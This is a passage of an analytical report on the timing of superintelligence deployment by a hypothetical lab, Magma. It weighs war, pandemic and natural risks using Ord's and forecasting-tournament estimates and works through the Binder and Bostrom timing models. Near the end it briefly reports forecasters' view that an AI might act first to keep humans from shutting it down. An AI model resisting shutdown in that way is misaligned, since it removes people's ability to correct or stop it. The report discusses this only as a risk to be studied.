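The effects of a shortage are harder to judge once it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its available computing power keeps growing. The lab resumes with more computing power than it had before, so it makes up part of the lost time. If computing power doubles every year and the lab stops for the whole of the second year, it reaches a milestone due at the end of the third year only about four months late. It also moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster than it would have without the pause. In the model, this can reduce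 the total risk because the lab spends less time at each stage. Bostrom considers this faster progress a danger because it gives the world less time to learn from weaker systems.

A war that destroyed chip factories would cause less of a rush of AI progress afterward than a voluntary pause would, because few unused chips would pile up. But researchers would keep improving their methods with the chips they had. Once new factories opened, those methods and a sudden supply of chips could produce very rapid progress.

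A war over Taiwan would probably delay the most dangerous AI systems, but also make them less safe when they arrived. The delay is more certain than the loss of safety. During the delay, Magma would have less computing power for safety research and fewer outside reviewers, and the government would be in a hurry. A war would therefore be a poor way to get the time for careful work that people who favour a pause in AI development want.

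The war could also be partly a result of AI development. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Beijing believed the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, it would have a new reason to cut off the chips. The technology newsletter Stratechery goes further and argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of action. Mike Gallagher, a former congressman and now head of defence at the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning in October 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机*.

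The traditional argument is that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion, because China needs the chips too. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that Dutch machines for printing circuits onto chips, rather than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, may be what deters a war. An invader who captured TSMC's factories would struggle to run them without foreign suppliers. This is a good reason not to invade for the factories, but it would not deter a government that only wanted to deny them to the United States.

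Export controls weaken the protection further, since China loses less from a war if it can't buy the chips anyway. Taiwan plans to make unauthorised exports of AI chips and servers to China a crime, according to *Тайвань рассматривает ужесточение ограничений на продажу чипов для искусственного интеллекта в Китай* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. TSMC's investment in American factories is $265 billion, according to the same article. Once those factories can supply the United States on their own, attacking Taiwan will do less to slow American AI. A government considering an attack for that purpose would therefore have a reason to attack before then.

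None of this makes a war likely. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that Taiwan is above all a political question for Beijing, and that China has a fragile economy and an army with little combat experience. Chinese leaders may also doubt that AGI is close. Lianhe Zaobao cites a March 2026 American intelligence assessment that an invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure. But Stratechery points out that Chinese missiles could destroy the factories without an invasion.

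Magma's leaders can't prevent such a war, but they can avoid making it more likely. Telling investors that the company is about to give the United States permanent military dominance, for instance, would feed the fear that could prompt an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to persuade American business and Beijing that stability there is worth protecting.

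### Ordinary dangers as AGI approaches

Bostrom argues that the background danger could change around the time AGI becomes possible, and that any dramatic change is more likely to be for the worse. The simplest comparison with the risk from AI, which treats the background danger as a constant (say 0.1% a year), would leave this out. Specialised AI systems could help more people make new and deadlier bioweapons or control vast swarms of drones. They could also disrupt politics and people's ability to tell what is true, or raise the stakes between states enough to trigger a major war, as in the Taiwan case.

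The same systems might instead make the world safer before anyone deploys AGI. Bostrom considers this possibility mainly for medicine. Most people who die today die of ageing and disease, so almost nothing but a medical breakthrough could lower death rates much. But new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people, so he doubts the improvement would come quickly.

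These reasons concern an individual's yearly chance of dying, which Bostrom's paper measures. They apply less to catastrophes, since a cure for cancer does nothing to prevent a nuclear war. In one example, he suggests that people might prefer to wait 50 years for AGI if they became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Over that wait, they would face about as much risk of death as they now face in 9.5 years: five years at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it. But the risk of war or an engineered pandemic would continue at its full rate. At 0.1% a year, it would add up to about 5% over the 50 years.

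Any hope that AI will protect against catastrophes has to rest on defensive uses, such as repairing software, spotting new diseases early or helping governments check that others are keeping an agreement. Software repairs could come quickly, but defences that depend on public health systems or diplomacy would take longer. Bostrom's pessimism is therefore reasonable, although it is based more on argument than on measurement.

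### Dangers that arrive by the calendar

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online essay that faster progress brings new problems sooner at almost the same rate as it brings solutions. He accepted that progress has made life much better and that better technology helps people cope with problems. But he argued that people themselves create nearly all the problems that could permanently change humanity's future, mostly through new technology. His essay challenges a general version of the idea that faster AI progress is safer because the world is dangerous without advanced AI.

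Suppose, for illustration, that humanity needs 100 years to become safe from everything, and that natural disasters carry an extinction risk of 0.01% a year. Before then, people will invent five dangerous technologies, each with a 2% chance of ending humanity when it arrives. If all progress happens twice as fast, humanity becomes safe in 50 years. The total risk from natural disasters falls from about 1% to 0.5%, but the risk from the five technologies stays at about 9.6%, because people still invent all of them.

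A commenter on the essay replied that the timing of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions doesn't depend on human progress, so humanity's fate may one day depend on how advanced it is when one happens. If progress continues for another thousand years, even a risk of 0.01% a year adds up to almost 10%. Christiano answered that the value of faster progress depends on how much risk it removes, not on this total. Speeding up progress by one year removes one year of exposure, which lowers the risk by about 0.01 percentage points whether progress continues for a century or a millennium. He also thought that work aimed at particular disasters would usually achieve more than faster progress in general, because so few people do it.

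The commenter's better argument was that societies have a long record of speeding up progress, but he saw little evidence that anyone could deliberately steer it in a safer direction. Christiano pointed to past successes in research on institutions and decision-making. An estimate of the yearly risk from asteroids can't settle their disagreement, because it was partly about what people can do in practice.

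Christiano's argument works best for transition risks, which people face once, when a technology arrives. But many inventions also leave a state risk behind, as nuclear weapons did, though politics can raise or lower it. The main hazards divide roughly as follows:

| Hazard | What brings it on | What faster general progress does |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics | The passing of time | Shortens the exposure |
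| War with existing nuclear weapons | The passing of time, at a rate that depends on politics | Shortens the exposure if it leads to a more secure world |
| Engineered pandemics and new weapons | New technology, then the passing of time | Brings the danger and the defences forward together |
| A war over chips | Politics and the AI race | May increase the danger |

Natural hazards give the clearest reason to develop AI quickly, but they also pose the smallest risk. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the risks humanity poses to itself exceeded the natural ones only with the development of the atomic bomb. He also believes that humanity will need better technology to survive natural hazards over millions of years. A delay of a few years makes almost no difference on that scale.

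Magma, however, would be speeding up AI in particular, not progress in general. If aligned superintelligence arrived before engineered pathogens became easy to make, it might protect people from them. This is the best argument for hurrying based on these hazards. It is weaker if the AI systems that come just before superintelligence also make the pathogens easier to design, because Magma would then be bringing that danger forward too.

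## How the threats compare in likelihood and severity

Natural disasters are the best understood of the threats from outside an AI project, and probably the least likely to end civilisation. The best-known comparison with the other threats is a table in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years:

- unaligned AI: 1 in 10
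- engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- unforeseen man-made dangers: 1 in 30
- other man-made dangers, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia: 1 in 50
- nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage: 1 in 1,000 each
- natural pandemics: 1 in 10,000
- all other natural hazards together: 1 in 10,000

Toby Ord put the total existential risk at 1 in 6 and warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found even that margin surprisingly narrow. Fairly well-established models exist for asteroid risk, but not for most of the other hazards.

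In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new risk estimates because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States had two years left, and the largest private funder of work on nuclear peace had left the field. He saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics or AI.

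### A tournament of forecasters

Ord's figures are one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from many people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) took part. They made forecasts alone, then compared them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The organisers couldn't check forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts instead.

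The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. They asked about pathogens at these thresholds only in separate surveys, because they feared that discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

Natural extinction is the one risk in Ord's table for which history provides direct evidence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000,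 the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, for which the same one-in-ten threshold gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

Only survivors can study their own history, so humanity's long record may be a matter of luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias affects the limits on extinction risk, using several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest, a species has the same chance of acquiring the ability every year, and correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached science would mostly have reached it early, so their histories would be short. The limits fail only if reaching science early is almost impossible, for example because it always takes about 200,000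 years, which the researchers consider implausible.

The result is an upper bound on the risk, and the true figure may be far lower. The bound covers only dangers that are no worse now than they were for early humans, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Even natural disease is a borderline case, because modern travel can spread it further.

The table puts the estimates side by side. The expert figures for AI, nuclear war and pathogens are medians among specialists in each field.

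| Estimate | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens | Other natural hazards | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice*: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.7% |
| Experts: catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.85% | – | 20% |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.05% | 9% |
| Experts: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.01% | – | 6% |
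| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.0043% | 1% |
| Survival record: likely ceiling on extinction per century | – | – | – | – | 0.11%, including disease | – |

The ranking of the threats depends on how severe an outcome has to be to count. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 100.

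### How much the forecasts are worth

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, while accepting that the tournament's forecasts may be wrong. That standard is not very high, since only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on pathogens, and Williams notes that the organisers recruited some experts because they already studied existential risk. In the online discussion of the results, one commenter quoted the full report as saying that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in such risks.

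The participants' general outlook may also have shaped their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and that few changed their minds during months of argument. The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every hazard. This could mean that better forecasters worry less, though Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which would help them guess each other's answers.

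Another commenter noted that in the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

On 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on three tests of language models, the experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models reached, while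 the superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

This is a reason to distrust the low AI figures in particular, since the forecasters probably expected slower progress than has occurred. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Magma's leaders expect to build transformative AI within a year, so these figures are more relevant to them than those in the table.

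*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody should base policy on such forecasts. The spread in the table supports much of this argument. Estimates of the AI risk run from 0.38% to 12%, a factor of about 32, though they don't all measure the same outcome. Estimates this far apart can't justify a choice that would change if the risk were twice as high. They are more useful for finding out which assumptions a choice depends on, and expressing them as yearly rates helps with that.

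### From a century to a year

If a hazard rate *h* is constant, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−100*h*). A risk of *p* per century means that this chance is 1 − *p*, so

*h* = −ln(1 − *p*)/100

Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 over the century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, and his 1 in 10 for AI to about 0.105%. If AI and the other hazards are independent, the chance of surviving the others is the overall chance of survival divided by the chance of surviving AI, (5/6)/(9/10), or about 92.6%. The risk from everything except AI is therefore 7.4%, or about 0.08% a year, close to the 0.1% that some simple models of AGI deployment use for the background danger.

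Subtracting 10% from 16.7% would give 6.7%, which is too low because it leaves out the cases in which another hazard would have struck if AI had not. Combining Ord's separate figures for the other hazards gives 8.7%, and the difference from 7.4% is about what one would expect from such heavily rounded numbers. Nearly all of the 8.7% comes from engineered pandemics and the two broad categories of other and unforeseen man-made dangers. Nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and every natural hazard together contribute about 0.3% per century, or 0.003% a year.

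The tournament's forecasts run from late 2022 to 2100, so the divisor for a yearly rate is about 78 instead of 100. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes, less 0.38% for AI, leaves about 0.62%, or 0.008% a year. That remainder is unreliable, because their medians for the non-AI hazards in the table add up to only about 0.09%, or 0.001% a year. The organisers asked about total risk separately, so the answers didn't have to agree, and some forecasters may have allowed for dangers that no question mentioned. Depending on whose figures they use, Magma's leaders could put the yearly non-AI risk anywhere from 0.001% to 0.08%.

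A single rate also hides changes over time. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100, from which we can work out a rough yearly rate of catastrophe for each period:

| Hazard | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Nuclear war | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

The nuclear rate is fairly steady, as expected of a state risk. The AI rate rises about thirtyfold after 2030, because most of the danger depends on systems that nobody had built in 2022. If all of Ord's 10% fell within one decade around the arrival of superintelligence, the rate in that decade would be about 1% a year, ten times the average for the century.

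### Whose AI the AI figure counts

The AI column covers the risk from everyone's AI, including a possible failure by Magma, a failure by a careless rival, and perhaps a thief's use of a stolen model. It therefore combines the risk from Magma's own project with some of the exogenous risk Magma faces.

It is also unclear which kinds of AI disaster Ord meant to include. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five candidates:

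- systems that don't try to do what their operators want
- systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator
- systems that follow what humanity believes it values, when its true values are different
- systems that destabilise the world as a by-product, for instance by upsetting nuclear deterrence

Ord's chapter concentrates on the first. It mentions deliberate misuse as another threat, without making clear whether the 1 in 10 covers it.

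Misuse of AI can also be counted under other risks. In his 2024 talk, Ord put language models that make pathogens easier to engineer under pandemics rather than AI. But the tournament's participants listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus could therefore count as an AI risk, a biological risk or both.

Suppose, for illustration, that Magma's own system accounts for a fifth of Ord's AI risk, and that rivals, thieves and people misusing AI account for the rest. The rest is four fifths of 0.105%, or 0.084% a year. Adding the 0.077% from all other hazards gives an exogenous risk of about 0.16% a year, about twice what Magma's leaders would get by leaving out the AI column. Slightly more than half of that exogenous risk would come from AI. Using the superforecasters' extinction figures for the named hazards, the share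 would be about three quarters.

If Magma is so far ahead that it accounts for nine tenths of the AI risk, the exogenous total drops to about 0.09% a year. Magma's share of the AI risk depends on its lead and on how careful its rivals are, and neither Ord nor the tournament estimated that share.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, one of the Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys, collected separate forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for a catastrophe of any origin that kills more than 10% of humanity and for one that AI directly causes. It considered some questions under specific scenarios of AI progress, which addresses one weakness of the 2022 figures. But the forecast for catastrophes "directly caused by AI" still doesn't distinguish between the risks from the most careful and least careful developers, and it might not include a war that began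 over AI.

Williams notes that the tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so participants had to guess what policies people would adopt. A forecaster who expected companies like Magma to do a lot of safety work would have given a lower estimate of the risk from AI, so Magma's leaders can't cite that low estimate as a reason to do less of the work.

### Hazards that strike together

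The figure of 7.4% for everything except AI assumes that the hazards are independent. They probably aren't, since a war between great powers can make an AI catastrophe more likely and the race to build AI can make a war more likely. The general rule is

chance of either = chance of AI catastrophe + chance of another catastrophe − chance that both would happen

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 16.7% and the risk from AI at 10%. The risk from other hazards is therefore 6.7% plus the chance that both an AI catastrophe and another catastrophe would happen. If the two are independent, that overlap is about 0.7 percentage points, which puts the risk from other hazards at about 7.4%. If the overlap is 3 points, because the same bad relations between states lead to both, the risk from other hazards is 9.7%, or about 0.1% a year. In the extreme case, where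 an AI catastrophe could occur only in a world that another hazard would also have destroyed, the risk from other hazards would be 16.7%.

The overlap also means that if most AI catastrophes would happen in worlds that a war or a pathogen would ruin anyway, Magma would save fewer worlds by aligning every AI system than the 10% suggests, unless the aligned systems also prevented the other disaster. Reducing a shared cause, such as hostility between the United States and China, would lower the figures in several columns of the table at once.

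### Which catastrophes leave a second chance

A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would be the deadliest event in history, but the survivors could rebuild and might still develop AI safely later. A misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody in a position to try again. The tournament's two thresholds give a rough measure of this difference, because dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests what share of catastrophes the forecasters thought would kill nearly everyone:

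| Hazard | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 7% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 33% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.2% |

These are ratios of medians from small groups, so small differences between them mean nothing. Still, both groups thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Uncertainty about the effects of a nuclear winter was a major reason the forecasters disagreed about extinction from nuclear war, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. They were also unsure how to estimate a base rate for such a rare event. Ord kept his nuclear estimate low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how present arsenals could kill everyone, though he now expects the arsenals to grow.

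Some forecasters argued that AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing people in remote places. Others replied that an AI system might act first to keep humans from shutting it down. If they are right, AI differs from natural hazards such as asteroids, because a system trying to stay in control would have a reason to stop survivors from recovering.

Some outcomes short of extinction are also irreversible. If AI systems took permanent control but let everyone live, Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe, but it would not count in the tournament. This may explain part of the gap between his 10% and the forecasters' lower figures for extinction. A pandemic that killed a billion people and then ended would count as a catastrophe in the tournament but probably would not count in *The Precipice*. Such events matter to Magma mainly because they could harm its safety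 work.

### An early attempt to weigh AI against the rest

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, used survey figures to model whether faster progress in AI would lower the total risk. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with five percentage points of that from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy spread the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that these other risks would become negligible once somebody developed advanced AI safely.

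If AI then arrives a year sooner, the world avoids 0.16 percentage points of other risk. The earlier arrival is harmful overall only if losing a year of preparation raises the AI risk by more than that, from 5% to above 5.16%. For an arrival ten years sooner, the AI risk would have to rise to about 6.65%. Open Philanthropy supposed, as an example, that 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk. Each year of research would then remove 0.125 points, slightly less than the 0.16 points of other risk that accumulate in a year, so on average faster AI would be safer.

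Ord's figures give the opposite result. If a 20-year delay halved his 10% risk from AI, each year of delay would remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, while the other hazards would add only about 0.08. Faster AI development would then be much more dangerous. The results differ because the 2008 participants attributed almost three times as much risk to everything else as to AI, whereas Ord attributes more to AI than to everything else combined.

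Open Philanthropy concluded only that the effect was unclear. It had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried than most people, and it listed several problems with the model. Dangers from new technology won't be spread evenly over the century. Advanced AI might do more against biological weapons than against nuclear ones. Research may also achieve more in the last years before advanced AI arrives than in earlier years. If so, an average over 20 years is a poor guide to the year in which Magma has to decide.

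### Thorstad's doubts

The assumption that safe AI would remove the other risks also matters to a philosophical dispute about high risk estimates. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls figures such as Ord's 1 in 6 and the 19% from the 2008 survey "alarmingly high". He accepts them for the sake of argument and asks whether they make preventing catastrophe more valuable, as people usually suppose.

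His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. That is five centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20%, and fifty at 2%. Halving the present century's risk from 20% to 10% gains 0.1 × 5, or half a century's worth of value. Halving it from 2% to 1% gains the same amount, 0.01 × 50. Halving a higher risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future it saves is proportionally shorter.

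*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, responds to the objection that later centuries could be better than this one by arguing that this makes the pessimist's position worse. If value grows steadily from century to century, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when risk is a constant 20% per century, but 50 times as much when it is 0.2%.

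The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 1,000 more, so halving this century's risk adds about 100 expected centuries. The "time of perils hypothesis" holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level, and Thorstad argues that there is good reason to doubt it.

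His argument concerns the value of the long-term future, so it doesn't reduce the reasons to protect people alive today. But if wars and engineered pathogens will stay as dangerous as the high estimates suggest, an aligned superintelligence that left those dangers in place would protect only a short future. Anyone who cites them as a reason to build superintelligence sooner, and who values it mainly for the sake of future generations, therefore has to show that it would lower the risk and keep it low for many centuries.

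## When waiting makes things safer and when it does not

Even if an aligned superintelligence would permanently remove the other dangers, Magma's leaders would still have to decide when to deploy it. Waiting gives researchers more time to make the system safer, but it also leaves the world exposed to outside threats for longer. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) offers a rule for timing deployment.

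### Binder's rule

Binder assumes that Magma can build a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe from then on and achieves its full potential. If it isn't, humanity goes extinct. Until somebody deploys a system, humanity faces extinction from other causes at a background hazard rate *λ*. The aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

That ending requires the world to survive the wait and the system to be aligned. If *S* is the chance of the first and *p* the chance of the second, the overall chance of success is *S* × *p*. While Magma waits, *S* shrinks by a fraction *λ* each year, and *p* grows as safety research advances. The product rises as long as *p* grows by a larger fraction than *S* shrinks, so waiting pays while

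(yearly gain in *p*) / *p* > *λ*

At *p* = 80%, for example, a year of research that adds two percentage points is a relative gain of 2.5%. This is far above a background hazard of 0.1%, so Magma should wait. At *p* = 99%, a year that adds only 0.05 points is a relative gain of about 0.05%, which is below the hazard, so Magma should not wait.

To turn this into a level of risk, let *r* = 1 − *p* be the chance that deployment ends in disaster, and suppose that research reduces it at a constant rate *k*. The yearly gain in *p* is then *k* × *r*. At the best moment to deploy, the gain from waiting equals the loss:

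*k* × *r* = *λ* × (1 − *r*), which gives *r*\* = *λ* / (*k* + *λ*)

Magma should wait while its risk is above *r*\* and deploy once it has fallen that far. With *λ* = 0.1% and *k* = 10%, *r*\* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, the chances develop as follows:

| Years of waiting | World survives the wait | Risk at deployment | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
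| 10 | 99.0% | 18.4% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 6.8% | 91.4% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| 60 | 94.2% | 0.1% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.002% | 90.5% |

The best time to deploy is after about 39 years. Deploying ten years earlier or later is less than one percentage point worse, while deploying at once is 45 points worse. With these numbers, Magma's leaders need to avoid deploying decades early but can miss the best year by some margin.

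The level of risk at which to deploy depends on the ratio of *λ* to *k*. When *k* is 10%, the background rates in the previous section, from 0.001% to 0.08% a year, give thresholds between 0.01% and 0.8%. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, a background hazard of 0.1% justifies deploying once the risk falls to about 9%. If research makes no progress, the rule is to deploy immediately, however dangerous the system, because a constant hazard would eventually kill everyone anyway. The background hazard also limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. If a system has a 50% chance of success today and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting more than about 690 years can't help, because the world would have less than a 50% chance of surviving that long.

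Binder's rule compares only one moment with the next, so a few years without progress in safety research don't prove that Magma should deploy. A later breakthrough might make up for the extra exposure.

A decision-maker who cares mainly about its own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly hazard at 1%. With *k* still at 10%, it would deploy at a risk of 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. This willingness to accept more risk also complicates the case for sharing safety techniques with everyone.

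### Adding a rival

Binder's model has no competing project, but we can add one, using invented numbers. Suppose a rival deploys its own system at a rate of *ρ* a year, as long as nobody else has done so, and that this system has a constant chance *q* of ending in disaster. If the rival's system works, humanity is as safe as if Magma's had worked.

Waiting now has a further effect. At rate *ρ*, the world gets a system with risk *q* instead of one with risk *r*, which changes the chance of disaster by *q* − *r*. The balance becomes

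*k* × *r* = *λ* × (1 − *r*) + *ρ* × (*q* − *r*), which gives *r*\* = (*λ* + *ρq*) / (*k* + *λ* + *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 30%, *q* = 30% and the other values unchanged, one reckless competitor raises the acceptable risk, *r*\*, from 1% to 0.091/0.401, or about 23%.

A system that is safer than the rival's may still not be safe enough to deploy. If Magma's risk is 28%, research lowers it by 2.8 points a year, while waiting adds only about 0.7 points a year, nearly all of it from the rival, so Magma should keep working. If its risk is 15%, research lowers it by 1.5 points a year and waiting adds about 4.6, so Magma should deploy.

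The new threshold is a weighted average of Binder's 1% and the rival's own risk. The sooner the rival is likely to deploy, the closer the threshold moves to *q*:

| Rival's risk of disaster | Rival deploys at 10% a year | At 30% a year | At 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% | 23% | 27% |
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 55% |

The first row is the same throughout because a rival that careful gives Magma no reason to hurry, however fast the rival moves. A rival that is always exactly as safe as Magma gives it no reason to hurry either, because *q* then equals *r*, the last term disappears from the balance, and the threshold falls back to 1%.

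A rival is a reason to hurry only to the extent that it is less safe than Magma, and a safer rival is a reason to wait. If Magma's risk is 40% and the rival's is 30%, Magma should wait about 5.7 years for its own risk to fall to 23%. There is about an 82% chance that the rival will have deployed by then, but the overall chance of success is 71%, compared with 60% if Magma deploys at once.

Magma's decision therefore depends heavily on how risky it thinks its competitors are, and competitors seldom judge each other generously. If its leaders believe that a rival's system carries a 60% risk when the real figure is 30%, they will deploy their own at a 45% risk and release a system more dangerous than the one they were trying to forestall.

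The extension also assumes that a rival's success is no worse than Magma's own, which would be an enmity of zero in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If Magma's leaders instead valued a rival's success half as much as their own, they would deploy at a risk of about 60% even against a rival exactly as safe as themselves. They would then be rushing because they wanted to win, and this would make humanity less likely to survive.

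Hurrying also helps only if Magma's system would stop the rival's system from doing harm. If Magma only sells its aligned model and the rival releases a misaligned one the following month, Magma's speed doesn't protect anyone from the rival's model.

Finally, a constant *ρ* leaves out Magma's lead. While the lead lasts, the threshold stays near 1% and Magma should almost certainly use the time for safety work. When the lead ends, *ρ* might jump to 30% and the threshold to 23%. At that threshold, a project should deploy if its own risk is 20%, but keep waiting if it is still 35%, even though it has lost its lead.

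### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Binder counts only extinction as a harm of waiting. Bostrom counts everyone who dies in the meantime, from any cause, and his conclusions favor much less waiting. In his paper on optimal timing, he takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist. He left for later an analysis from an impersonal view, which would also count people who might live in the future.

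His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 more years on average. If a launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

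(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, these limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which a gamble between dying now and living for 1,400 years gives the same average years of life as the status quo. Few people would take such a gamble at close to those odds, and Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he did not mean the figure as an "acceptable" level of risk. The model also compares only two options, so it can't show that launching at 97% is better than working on safety for ten years first. It also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. One commenter questioned this assumption, and the limit depends heavily on it. The limit would fall to about 77% if only a tenth of people received the longer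 life, and to about 25% if only one in a hundred did.

Bostrom likens deployment to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. A patient may sensibly accept a dangerous operation, but may also delay it if surgeons are improving quickly. Bostrom's second model therefore lets the risk fall over time, as Binder's does.

### Why ordinary deaths matter so much

An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a yearly chance of dying of 1/40, or 2.5%. Call this *m*₀, and let *m*₁ be the chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. Solving Bostrom's formula for the risk at the best launch date gives

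*r*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with ordinary mortality in place of the extinction hazard. The small correction *m*₁ accounts for the people who would still die after a successful launch. When safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the threshold is about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's model.

The next table gives both thresholds and, for a system whose risk is now 50%, the best waiting time:

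| Fall in AI risk each year | Threshold, counting extinction only (0.1%) | Best wait | Threshold, counting all deaths (2.5%) | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 170 years | 69% | None |
| 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.14% | 8.4 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 0.04% | 3.1 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

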